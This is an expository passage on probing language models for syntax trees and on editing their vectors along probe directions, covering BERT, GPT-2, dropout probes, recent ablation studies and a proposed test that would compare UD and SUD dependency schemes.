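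The edits had no consistent effect on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" After the edits, the probe found the intended tree, but the answers did not shift as they should have. The researchers suggested that this model might not use the syntactic information, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

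### When the model stores the tree twice

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that negative result. If a vector contains two copies of the same information, the probe may learn to read one copy while the later layers use the other. Editing the vector through the probe then changes only the copy that the later layers don't use.

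To check for such copies, they split each 768-number vector in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth. In the original BERT, the halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole vector contained 2.7. If the halves held different information, the whole vector would contain about 4.8 nats, so most of the information must be in both halves.

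They solved this by training the probe with dropout, which hides a random share of its inputs. Because any number may be hidden, the probe has to learn to use all the copies. For the question-answering model, they used sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Edits at layer 2 shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% with ordinary probes and by roughly 20% with probes trained with 50% dropout. Dropout also gave depth probes a clear effect on the original BERT, where they had little or none before.

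Dropout made the probes less accurate at recovering trees, so the probe with the best score is not necessarily the best guide to what the model uses.

Editing vectors towards the correct parse could improve answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" On the sentences the researchers used to choose their settings, dropout probes reached an F1 (overlap with the correct answer) of up to 75.8, compared with 73.4 for the best ordinary probe.

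In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, none of the probes changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. One of these models was 99% accurate on examples designed to require syntax, such as judging whether "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". It may have solved them without a parse tree, or used syntactic information in a form that these probes didn't reach.

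### Editing an unfinished parse in GPT-2

A decoder has to predict the next word before the sentence is complete, so it can't use a finished tree. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) therefore probed GPT-2 for the state of a parser that reads from left to right. This parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step it joins the top two trees with an edge in either direction, or moves on to the next word.

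"Even though the band left the party" can be parsed in two ways. If "the party" is the object of "left", a new subject should follow. Otherwise, "the party" can be the subject of the next clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". The researchers edited GPT-2's vectors towards each of these parses and measured the probability of continuations that fit them.

The paper compared three probes. The first turned the structural probe's distances and depths into probabilities for the parser's steps. The second gave the vectors of the top two words on the stack to a small neural network, and the third used no explicit stack. Only edits made with the second probe changed GPT-2's predictions as expected. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the small GPT-2, where continuations like "went on" became several times more likely. The paper reports an increase of about eightfold, or 3 nats,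 but 3 nats would be about twentyfold.

This is evidence that GPT-2 uses information about unfinished parses, although Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. It doesn't support the more specific claim that GPT-2 uses squared distances after a linear map, since the probe built on those distances failed. That failure isn't conclusive, because a probe can miss the copy of the information that the model uses, but the researchers trained the probes they used for edits with dropout, which should have reduced this risk.

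### Interventions in 2025 and 2026

Most recent interventions along probe directions either concern structures other than parse trees or measure something other than the model's output. For example, Chen and Chin swapped the main verb's vector and measured the change in the probe's distances. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removes averaged syntactic information from sentence vectors and likewise tests the effect with other probes.

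Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did measure the output in *H-Probes*. They asked models to find paths through small binary trees and trained distance and depth probes on the vectors for the nodes. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, they removed the six dimensions that the probes used. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six dimensions in which the model's vectors varied most during its reasoning. On mathematical word problems, removing the distance probe's dimensions lowered this model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random dimensions. In a chat model of the same size, accuracy fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random dimensions.

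Probes given more dimensions of the original vectors were more accurate, but removing what they found had less effect on the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for probes of other concepts. Ordinary linear probes partly follow directions that have little influence on later layers. Restricting the probes to influential directions made them better at steering the model's text, by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and they still detected the concepts almost as well as before.

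Removing the directions a probe uses doesn't necessarily remove the information it detects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that encoded which language a text was in. The original probe often failed afterwards, but a newly trained one still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. If an ablation leaves the model's output unchanged, the model may be using the information that remains.

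Researchers can also look for the directions without a probe. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a rotation of the vector space to find the direction that, when altered, best produces a desired change in the output. The method needs pairs of sentences with different expected outputs, but no annotated trees. A direction found this way affects the output by design, but it may not correspond to anything in a parse tree.

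### Could an edit decide between UD and SUD?

No published study appears to have compared the effects of UD and SUD edits on a model's predictions. Kulmizev and colleagues compared only how well probes recover the two kinds of tree. The nearest causal evidence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which compares edits that follow sentence structure with edits that follow only word order. For changes such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, the structural edits were highly accurate and the word-order edits were not. This result favours structure over word order, but it doesn't help choose between UD and SUD because both describe structure.

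To test whether the model uses UD or SUD trees, researchers would have to use ambiguous sentences, as Tucker and colleagues did, and edit the model's representation from one reading to the other, once with a UD probe and once with a SUD probe. Editing from a sentence's UD tree to its SUD tree would not be a useful test, because both trees describe the same reading and so neither scheme predicts that the next word should change.

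Many ambiguous sentences would not distinguish well between UD and SUD. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy has the telescope. Switching between these readings changes the same 15 of the 28 distances between words in both schemes, and each distance changes by the same amount, exactly one edge, in both. Any difference in effect would have to come from what the probes learned from their other training sentences.

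The sentence "She slept in the house by the lake" would be more useful. "By the lake" can describe the house or where she slept. "Slept" and "house" are one edge apart in UD and two in SUD, so attaching the phrase to one word instead of the other changes the distances by different amounts in the two schemes. A fair test would keep the total size of the edits equal, use dropout for both probes, and repeat the edits in random directions.

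If UD edits consistently changed the predictions more, the UD probe's directions would be closer to those the model uses. This would be better evidence for UD than a higher attachment score, because tall trees can lower a score without affecting the model's output. It still wouldn't show that the model's structure is a UD tree, since both probes could be approximating a structure that neither scheme describes.
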